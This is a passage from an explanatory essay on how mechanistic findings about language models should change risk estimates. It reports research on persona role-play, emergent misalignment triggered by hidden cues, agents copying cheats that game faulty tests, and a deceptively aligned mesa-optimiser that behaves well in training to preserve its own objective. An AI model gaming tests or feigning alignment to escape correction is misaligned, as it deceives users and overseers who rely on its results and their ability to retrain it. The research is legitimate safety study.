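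Some claims about risk resemble claims about minds. If an analyst fears that a model is hiding a goal, the explanation that it is repeating a phrase from its training data may compete with hers. She can check whether the model keeps reaching the same outcome by different means when circumstances change, which the wasp with her cricket did not do. She doesn't have to settle whether the model is conscious or wants anything in the human sense.

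### How far one finding should move an estimate

Bayes' rule turns all this into a calculation. Let G be the hypothesis that a capacity is general, and let M be the finding of a particular mechanism. Then

P(G | M) / P(not G | M) = [P(G) / P(not G)] × [P(M | G) / P(M | not G)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that researchers would find this mechanism if the capacity were general, divided by the probability that they would find it if the capacity were not. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and finding the mechanism doesn't change how likely the capacity is to be general.

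Suppose a model has found security flaws in several programs, and an analyst gives a 30% chance that it could find flaws in code unlike any in its training data. The table shows what she should conclude from each of four possible findings on its own. The figures for how often researchers would see each finding are invented.

| What researchers find | Chance of seeing it if the capacity is general | Chance of seeing it if it isn't | Estimate that the capacity is general |
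|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs on multiplication and addition | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| It has stored many known flaws | 45% | 90% | 18% |
| It found every flaw by matching the code to a stored example | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| It follows each value through the program and checks where it ends up | 60% | 5% | 84% |

In the third row, her starting odds are 3 to 7 and the likelihood ratio is 5/60, or 1/12. The new odds are 3 to 84, a probability of about 3%, so the ordinary explanation in that row justifies a large drop in her estimate. The explanation in the fourth row is just as ordinary, since it describes a routine procedure with no goals or general intelligence, but it should nearly triple her estimate.

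The details matter in the second row because a model with a general ability may also have memorised many examples, just as a person who can multiply still remembers that seven eights are 56. So finding stored examples is only moderate evidence against generality. Finding that the model relied only on them is much stronger evidence, if the researchers examined a fair sample of its successes.

If she looks for the third mechanism and doesn't find it, that should also change her estimate, raising it from 30% to about 50% on the same figures. She should be careful about where the 5% and the 60% come from, ideally using systems where researchers know both the mechanism and the behaviour, such as small networks trained for the purpose. Even these can surprise people. Gibson and colleagues found that a circuit for recognising familiar chains could sometimes handle new ones, so anyone who had put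 the chance of seeing such a circuit in a general system near zero would have been far too confident.

A direct test can outweigh the evidence from the mechanism. Suppose researchers find the third mechanism, and the analyst then tries the model on newly written programs with new kinds of flaw. The model passes a test that it would pass 80% of the time if the capacity were general and 1% of the time if it weren't. If the test result doesn't otherwise depend on the earlier finding, her estimate of the probability that the capacity is general rises from 3% to about 74%. She should conclude that the researchers probably missed something when they examined the earlier successes.

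All these figures concern whether the capacity is general, but some harms don't require a general capacity. A hospital that runs old, unpatched software is at risk even from a model that only matches code to known flaws, so the fall from 30% to 3% gives it no reason to delay the update.

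## If a capacity can be realised in many ways, does it matter which way was found?

The hospital needs its update no matter how the model finds flaws. Someone could extend this reasoning to every kind of harm and conclude that the mechanism behind a capacity never matters to risk. Philosophers of mind worked out most of the ideas behind this argument when writing about pain and psychology.

### Functions and what performs them

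Some philosophers in the mid-twentieth century held that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam objected that this theory is very ambitious, because it requires one physical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all have whenever they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could have. He admitted that evolution might have produced such a state, since octopuses and mammals have nearly identical eyes that developed from different kinds of cells. But the theory was meant to cover every psychological state, so it would be refuted if even one, such as hunger, were a different physical state in octopuses than in mammals.

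Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. On this view, a creature is in pain if it has a state with the right connections to what it senses, what it does and its other states. Putnam described such connections with a machine table. The table for a coin-operated turnstile has two states. When the turnstile is locked, a coin unlocks it and a push does nothing. When it is unlocked, a push lets one person through and locks it again. The same table describes a turnstile made of gears and one controlled by a chip. An animal's table would be vastly larger and would contain probabilities, and Putnam thought it would have to include something like preferences and an ability to learn.

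Philosophers call this view functionalism. If many different physical states can all be pain, then pain is multiply realizable, and each of those states is a realizer of pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that everyday objects such as mousetraps are multiply realizable too. Cummins's analysis of capacities also allows for this, because two assembly lines can divide the work differently and produce the same car.

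Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) applied the idea to scientific laws. Gresham's law in economics holds that bad money drives out good, because people spend their debased coins and keep the sound ones. People have paid each other with strings of shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, so a physical description of all these payments would be what Fodor called "wildly disjunctive", a list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". Economists can still test Gresham's law, and Fodor held that the truth of such a law often doesn't depend on the payments having anything physical in common.

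### From functions to harm

Neither Putnam nor Fodor drew a conclusion about risk, but it is easy to construct one from their work:

1. How much harm a system causes depends on what it does.
2. Different mechanisms can make systems do exactly the same things.
3. Learning which of these mechanisms a system has therefore tells us nothing about how much harm it will cause.

If this is right, learning whether the mechanism is ordinary or strange should not change anyone's estimate of the risk. The reasoning is sound when the second step applies, because all the candidate mechanisms then imply the same probability of harm.

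However, an analyst can rarely know that it applies. She has usually seen a model's behaviour only in tested cases, and two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in all of those cases but different behaviour elsewhere. Both explanations of how Tony the terrier opened the gate fitted what a visitor saw, but they led to different predictions about a new latch.

### A machine that looks up its replies

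In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined an extreme case of a familiar capacity with an unimpressive mechanism: a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps basing those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further message, it does the same with the conversations that match everything said so far.

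Nobody could build this machine, because even if people had only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn, a ten-turn conversation would require about 10³⁰ stored replies. But it is possible in principle, and it would hold a sensible conversation whatever anyone typed. Block still concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. He thought it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He claimed only that some mechanisms, such as a lookup table, rule intelligence out. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes even this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

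The risk does not depend on who is right in that dispute. Suppose the programmers had modelled the replies on a swindler instead of Aunt Bertha. A victim who sent money would lose just as much as if a real swindler had typed the same words. The explanation that the machine only looks up stored replies would be true and ordinary, but it would give no reason to expect less harm from any conversation in the table.

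It would, however, give good reason to expect limits. The machine can't reply after the hour ends. Its programmers finished their work before this morning's news, so it can't build a fraud around that news unless the victim types it in. A table small enough to build would also lack replies at nearly every turn of the conversation.

Another of Block's examples shows how knowing a mechanism can let someone predict a failure that past results don't indicate. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Both grandmasters face first-rate play during the match, whatever his method. But anyone who discovers the method can predict that Jones will play much worse if one of them leaves.

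### The clock and the pizza

Real neural networks can also reach the same answers by different methods. Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as when a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of a clock's 12. The two main methods they found both begin by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30 degrees apart, so 3 is at 90 degrees and 10 is at 300.

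The clock method adds the angles. For 10 + 3 it gets 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1.

The pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3, this is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. The other pairs that make 1 are 12 and 1, 11 and 2, 9 and 4, 8 and 5, and 7 and 6, and their midpoints are all on the same straight line through the centre as the midpoint of 10 and 3. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The area closest to each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

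Unlike the clock method, this method fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. All the lines cross there, so the midpoint can't distinguish the first sum, 8, from the second, 10.

Each method gives every candidate answer c a score, and the network chooses the answer with the highest score. For the sum a + b, the scores are

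clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbours, here 30 degrees. The correct answer makes cos(w(a + b − c)) equal to 1. Its score under the clock method is therefore always 1, while its score under the pizza method depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

| Sum | Correct answer | Its score by the clock method | Its score by the pizza method |
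|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

For 1 + 7, the pizza method gives every answer a score of 0, so it has no basis for choosing among them.

No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs nearly are, and these are also hard for the pizza method. The trained networks compensated by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle could be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles. A pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% with one circle left. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while a clock network still got everything right.

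When intact, both networks answered all 3,481 possible questions correctly. Anyone who only wants the sums has no reason to care which method produced them, which is the case the argument from functionalism describes. But the method matters to an engineer who wants to shrink the network by deleting parts that seem unimportant. If it is a pizza network, she should check the nearly opposite pairs first.

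These networks can easily be tested on every question, but a language model can receive far more prompts than anyone could try. Knowing the language model's mechanism is valuable mainly because it suggests which untested prompts could give a different result. For instance, the two in-context circuits that Gibson and colleagues found both handled familiar chains well, but could usually be distinguished by their results on new chains.

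### Which differences count

Two networks nearly always differ, if only in the exact values of their weights, so we need a way to decide when they have different mechanisms. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro raised this problem for multiple realizability in 2000. He argued that if the supposed realizers of a mental state share whatever makes them work, they are a single realizer, and psychology can be reduced to a lower-level science. If they don't share this, it is hard to see how any law could hold for all of them. *Comments and criticism on multiple realization and the special sciences* quotes his article as saying that sciences such as psychology then have either "no ontological independence" or "no empirical laws". That reply rejects the dilemma on the grounds that Shapiro overlooked the most important source of multiple realization.

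Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, later proposed four conditions. The Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017), a short article by the same two philosophers, applies them to watches. A digital and an analogue watch are different realizations of a watch because they meet all four:

- **They belong together under one classification.** Both are watches, as opposed to toasters.
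- **They belong apart under another.** A jeweller would repair them differently.
- **What separates them is also what makes them the same kind of thing.** The circuits and the gears differ, and they are also what keeps the time. Two corkscrews with handles of different colours fail here, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks.
- **The difference exceeds ordinary variation within a kind.** Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths fail here.

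Polger and Shapiro argue that, by this standard, the evidence that minds are widely multiply realized is much weaker than most philosophers have assumed. They were asking whether psychology can be reduced to neuroscience, but their conditions also suggest a test for risk. A difference between two mechanisms matters if it would change what the system does in a plausible situation, or how it responds to a measure people might take. The difference between the clock and the pizza therefore matters to the engineer who wants to delete circles, but not to a user who wants to know when a meeting ends.

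The level of description also matters. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each cluster of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the clusters together pick out one. On this account, the networks share an algorithm but carry it out differently. Both descriptions may be correct, but the engineer would need the more detailed one to foresee the problem with nearly opposite pairs.

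### Jade, and the next model

Suppose that researchers correctly identify the mechanism behind an ability in one model, and its developer then releases a new model with the same ability. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, explains why the finding may not apply to the new model. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. Imagine that millions of pieces of jade have all turned out to be green, but that every piece was jadeite. They are excellent evidence that the next piece of jadeite will be green, but no evidence about nephrite.

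One could object that any kind can be split in this way. Emeralds are either African or non-African, yet a green African emerald is good evidence that emeralds from elsewhere are green. Kim replies that all emeralds are similar in the respects that matter, so their origin makes no difference, whereas jadeite and nephrite differ in those respects. He thinks pain might be like jade. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains work, and we shouldn't expect the same of Martians with very different brains. He infers that there could be no single science of pain, only a separate theory for each type of structure.

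McClamrock rejects this conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*, and temperature gives some reason to think that Kim went too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that temperature is one thing in a gas and another in a solid, and that even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature. In all these cases, heat flows from hotter to colder. But the law relating a gas's temperature to its pressure doesn't apply to a brick. So some generalisations hold for every realiser, while others hold only because of a particular one.

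Some claims about language models depend on how the model works, and others don't. "This code will get an attacker into the unpatched server" is true whichever model wrote the code. "Models that can write such code fail on new kinds of flaw" may be true only of models that work by matching stored examples. If the next model finds flaws by following values through a program, even a long record of earlier models' failures is weak evidence that it will fail too. Likewise, a worrying mechanism found in one model may be absent from its successor.

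How often mechanisms change between language models is an open question, but they changed easily in the modular addition networks. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention, the component that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The clock method has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which attention can do. The pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which the network's other layers compute easily. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. Many networks used neither method. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers.

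All these networks learned the same task. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, so if two mechanisms give the same outputs on the training data, training on that data doesn't favour either one. Other influences, such as the network's design and its random starting point, then determine which mechanism forms. A new model with nearly the same design and training as the old one is more likely to share its mechanism than to have a different one, but researchers should check this.

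The analyst can include this uncertainty in her estimate. Suppose the old model's mechanism implies only a 3% chance that the model could find new kinds of flaw. She thinks it 70% likely that the new model works the same way, and if it doesn't, she puts its chance of finding new kinds of flaw at 50%. Her estimate for the new model should be 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 17%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the mechanism has changed, so better evidence about the old model would barely lower it.

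### How many explanations fit one network

In the studies so far, the researchers knew which mechanism they had found. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual standards of evidence are strict enough to single out one mechanism. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are many equivalent ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. The network was small enough for the team to search exhaustively, which is impossible with a language model.

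Researchers commonly look for a mechanism in one of two ways. The first way is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, and then work out what each unit in it does. In the XOR network, 85 different circuits gave perfect answers, and each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations. The second way is to start with a candidate algorithm, look for units that correspond to its steps, and change those units to see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried only two algorithms this way. Both matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

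Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations the circuit method found rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

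These results don't show that explanations of language models are equally arbitrary. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has very few cases to fit. A richer task should rule out more candidates, and the reduction from training on several functions suggests that it does. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but say that someone would have to show why. Their first method also has a weakness in networks of any size, because a circuit that works when researchers remove everything else may not be the part that the intact network relies on.

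Having several explanations doesn't always matter. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, for example, describe motion using different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Likewise, an analyst doesn't need to choose between explanations of a model if all those that fit imply that the model will fail on new kinds of flaw. If they disagree about this, she knows to ask for a test of it. If two equally likely explanations imply a 2% and a 40% chance that the model could find a new kind of flaw, her estimate should be 21% until someone runs the test. If the researchers had reported only the first explanation that fitted, she might have settled on 2%.

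## Can a model that infers a character from its context do harm by acting it out?

The hidden patterns in the examples of implicit inference so far were mostly subjects and formats, such as a biography or a keen eater's diary. But people's reasons for writing shape a text as much as its subject does. To predict a car dealer's next sentence well, a model has to take into account that he wants to sell the car. The hidden source of a text can therefore be an author with aims, and predicting that author's next words means producing what someone with those aims would write.

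### Inferring an author

Andreas (2022) claimed in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer rough, partial versions of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text in the prompt. Andreas also claimed that these inferences affect what a model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% fitted the first type, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. Partway through an article, a simple formula applied to the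 network's internal activity identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activity to the average for the first type, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network's articles gave no consistent account of the invented world, since they contradicted one another, but the network could write as any of the three types of author.

Larger models show something similar on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With a standard introduction, a model gave truthful answers about 38% of the time. An introduction that attributed the answers to a careful professor raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Neither introduction contained information about the questions, so the model had the same facts available each time and differed only in how often it stated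 them. Andreas stresses that such results cover only a narrow range of beliefs and desires. He also notes that people can prompt a model to imitate a writer with malicious intentions.

### Playing a part

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied this idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. A simple chatbot is a base model with a hidden introduction, like the opening of a play, that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model plays the assistant by continuing the script. As the conversation grows, it can influence the model more than the introduction does, and a user can draw the model into a different part without meaning to.

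Unlike an actor, who usually knows the part in advance, the model hasn't settled on a character. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is supposed to think of an object but never picks one. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. In the same way, many characters may fit a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out.

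Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no hidden agent behind the roles a chatbot plays, and that "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the threats didn't reveal any goals of the underlying model.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that role-play can still do harm. Suppose somebody prompts a model to play a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the model has to lie to the first about the age and to the second about the mileage, and both may pay too much. Shanahan and colleagues also think a chatbot playing a character with an instinct for self-preservation could do at least as much harm as a real person under serious threat, once it can send email or use a bank account. Its training text contains many stories about AI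 systems that turn on people to save themselves.

Playing a character can make a model much more likely to do harm, but it can't give the model skills it lacks. A model playing a chess champion, for example, still plays only as well as its own ability allows. A model playing a villain can therefore do more harm as its abilities improve.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models and weren't sure how far their account would hold after post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that it largely holds. In their view, pre-training gives a model a large cast of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe a test in which researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words that implied a secret goal. The model went on to write that its goal was making paperclips, a stock example in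 writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that anything in post-training rewarded this goal, and think the model chose what a fictional AI in that position would want. They leave open whether a model also has aims of its own outside its characters.

### Who controls the part

This could seem reassuring. If the model plays a villain only when the text calls for one, whoever writes the text decides whether there is a villain. The developer writes the introduction, chooses which documents and tools the model can use, and can end the character by ending the conversation. An aim that exists only while a text suggests it can't last for months until an opportunity arises. Bonial and colleagues rely on a similar idea when they argue that the user's examples always limit what a model does in context.

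The argument gives good reason to worry less about a stable hidden aim. To pursue a secret plan, a model would need to have the same aim in many unrelated conversations, including those where nothing hints at it. If a model makes alarming remarks only when the prompt suggests a sinister role, that is evidence against such an aim.

But the argument assumes that somebody controls the whole context, and nobody does when a model reads web pages, incoming email and the work of other models. The model also writes part of its own context, and what it writes depends partly on chance. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and happens to choose "sentient" as the next word. The most plausible continuation is then by somebody who believes rutabagas are sentient, although no user asked for such an author. A character that begins this way can last as long as its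 words remain in the context, or in notes that the model reads later.

An analyst who accepts the role-play account should therefore split her estimate according to what the model reads:

P(harm) = P(bad cue) × P(harm, given a bad cue) + P(no bad cue) × P(harm, given no bad cue)

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains a cue for a harmful character, and the model does harm in 30% of those tasks and in no others. In a million tasks, it will do harm about 300 times. A safety test of 1,000 prompts without the cue will find no harm. If the company screens the model's inputs so that only one task in 100,000 contains the cue, the number falls to about three. Screening would help much less if the model had the same harmful aim whatever it read. Knowing that the harm depends on the cue therefore gives the company a good way to reduce the risk, but it is no reason to leave the inputs unscreened.

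### When the bad examples are in the training data

A cue can lead a model to do harm without describing a villain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the original study, reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour that follows training on, or exposure to, a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. The training set had 6,000 examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but only 6% of the time on a broader set of 48, so the measured rate depends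 heavily on which questions are asked.

The original team also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. One possible explanation is that the model infers what sort of person wrote the code. A programmer who slips security holes into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, and someone like that may well give bad medical advice too. Supplying a flawed example to a teacher is not evidence of either trait. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way, saying that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the replies in the training data.

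Here the evidence about the character goes into the weights, which works like a change in the prior. The character can then appear without any cue in the prompt, so even someone who controls the whole context can get a villainous character they didn't ask for.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model separately on each version of the code. The models trained on the teaching version gave misaligned answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0% of the time) as those trained on the original (1.8% to 5.2%). In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a larger model on six kinds of bad example. Some of the models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned AI systems. This is some evidence against the idea that the training brings out one coherent villain, although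 a dishonest villain might also describe itself that way.

Cues can also hide emergent misalignment from the people testing for it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. On the usual questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python text, the rate rose to 22.3%. The instruction resembled the coding tasks in training, but nobody reading it would take it for a request to misbehave. Knowing that the role depends on a cue does little to reassure a developer who doesn't know what the cue is.

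### The same advice as an example and as a document

Bad examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. The cause could be the harmful text itself, or its presentation as behaviour for the model to continue. To find out which, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, kept the harmful text fixed and changed only its presentation. They presented eight pieces of reckless advice either as answers an assistant had already given, with a space for the next answer, or as excerpts from documents to consult. Then they asked the model one of 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. They repeated this with ten sets of financial advice and ten sets of advice about extreme sports. A second model rated the answers, and the team counted an answer as misaligned if it made sense but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

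The table shows how often Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers.

| Subject of the harmful advice | Presented as behaviour to continue | Presented as a document |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% |

The gap appeared with every set of advice. It was nearly as large when Liu and colleagues counted only the 35 questions unrelated to money, physical risk, health or crime. Human raters who didn't know how the advice had been presented also found a similar gap. One question was about loneliness after a move abroad. The model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home when the reckless advice appeared as earlier answers. When the same advice appeared as a document, the model suggested learning a few phrases of the language and getting to know people.

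Inference about the author explains this gap well. A quoted document has its own author, whose recklessness is poor evidence about the assistant who will write the next answer. Training seems to show a similar pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on human-written documents about villains did not reliably make them misaligned, while training on instructions and responses made from the same content did.

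Some other results fit the explanation less well. Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful answers in the assistant's own earlier turns, without asking Gemini to continue in the same way. The rate of misaligned answers was only 4.8% for finance and 1.0% for sports, although those turns ought to be excellent evidence about the assistant. Adding a request to continue the pattern raised both rates to about 50%. In a smaller test with financial advice, the rate fell from about 41% with two examples to about 8% with 64, whereas an ideal Bayesian reader would grow more confident with each example. Gemini refused more often as the prompts grew longer, perhaps because post-training had made it better at recognising a long run of harmful answers.

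Following instructions may explain part of the effect. When the advice in the prompt was safe, asking the model to continue the pattern had no bad effect, as expected if it was following instructions. Liu and colleagues accept this possibility and don't claim to have identified a single mechanism.

The effect also varies greatly between models. Grok 4.1, from xAI, gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the financial examples and never after the documents. Kimi K2.5 showed a smaller gap, and only when the examples contained false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap, but each gave only 32 answers per presentation. A model with a true misalignment rate of 9% would still have about a one in twenty chance of giving no misaligned answers in 32. The results are good evidence that these three models are less susceptible than Gemini, but weaker evidence that they are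 immune.

The source of the harmful answers also affected some models more than others. When the answers came from a software tool and the user asked for more of the same, Gemini complied nearly as often as when they came from the assistant. Grok's rate for finance fell from 35.2% with the assistant as the source to 1.0% with the tool. All these models learn from context, so an analyst can infer little from that fact about how often a bad context will make a particular model misbehave.

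One result supports the view that whoever controls the context controls the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues used a system message (a developer's instruction that takes priority over the user's) to tell Gemini to treat the harmful text as untrusted evidence. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40–56% to zero. They did not test whether attackers could get around such a message by adapting their text.

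### Cheating that spreads between agents

Researchers wrote or selected the bad examples in those tests, but AI agents that work in teams can give each other examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to say so if they couldn't complete the task. Some wrote code that gave the wrong answer the faulty test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading to get a passing score.

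Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also spread without the marks. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

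In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a single sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents who were in teams with an empty record and weren't given it.

Copying from context could explain much of the spread. An agent whose correct program keeps failing can look in the record and find one that passes. Agents often copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, which makes sense if they were looking for a method. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. But looking for a method can't be the whole explanation, because agents copied identical code much more often when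 it was marked as accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the rate from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission. Agents may also treat it as evidence of how this team behaves, which would be another case of inferring a character, but the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

The habit lasted about as long as the conversation. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. This is what we would expect if roles depend on cues, and it is evidence against a lasting wish to cheat.

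Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. This doesn't settle which company's models are safer, because Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid's tasks were also all of one kind, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

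If copying explained all of the cheating, and no agent had any aim beyond producing code that passed, an analyst would have less reason to fear that the same agents will deceive people in other settings. But the customer who relies on the test results still receives a program written to satisfy a faulty test, and it will give the same wrong answers as one from an agent that meant to deceive. If the team shares its record, the customer may receive many such programs, because every agent that reads the record can copy an accepted cheat.

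## Can an ordinary mechanism turn out to be a goal-seeking one?

An explanation sounds ordinary partly because it doesn't mention goals, but people can often describe the same mechanism with or without them. Suppose a model reads that 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and predicts that 3 will go with 6. One researcher reports that it fitted a straight line to two points, which any spreadsheet can do. Another reports that the model contains an optimiser that searches for the rule with the smallest error. Both may be right. The second description alarms some AI safety researchers because of an argument about what training can produce.

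### Optimisers that training creates

The argument comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

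The procedure that trains a neural network is an optimiser, since it searches for weights that do well in training. The resulting network may also be an optimiser. If it is, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and its internal objective may differ from the one its developers used in training. For example, a system rewarded for reaching the door in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things, and it would do equally well in those mazes either way. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, a system that looks for red things would skilfully find its way to the red object instead of the door.

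Training might produce such a network because search copes well with variety. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of this, in which the total effort that goes into getting each situation right is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Here P is the effort available in training, N is the number of situations that each need a different response, and x is the amount of searching the network does in each one. Building in that much search uses up f(x) of the training effort. Suppose each unit of search uses up 10 units of training effort. With 5 situations, that takes 2 units of training away from each situation and adds only 1 unit of search. With 100 situations, it takes away 0.1 and still adds 1. Text prediction covers a huge variety of situations, so "developers only trained it to predict text" is a poor reason to rule out search inside a language model.

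The most worrying case is a network that behaves well in training so that it can keep its objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that makes five runs across a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. Training can change the robot only during the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, training will replace its objective and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can reach B on the other three. To behave like this, a network would need an objective that extends across changes to its weights, some knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that the changes will stop. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future systems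 would.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

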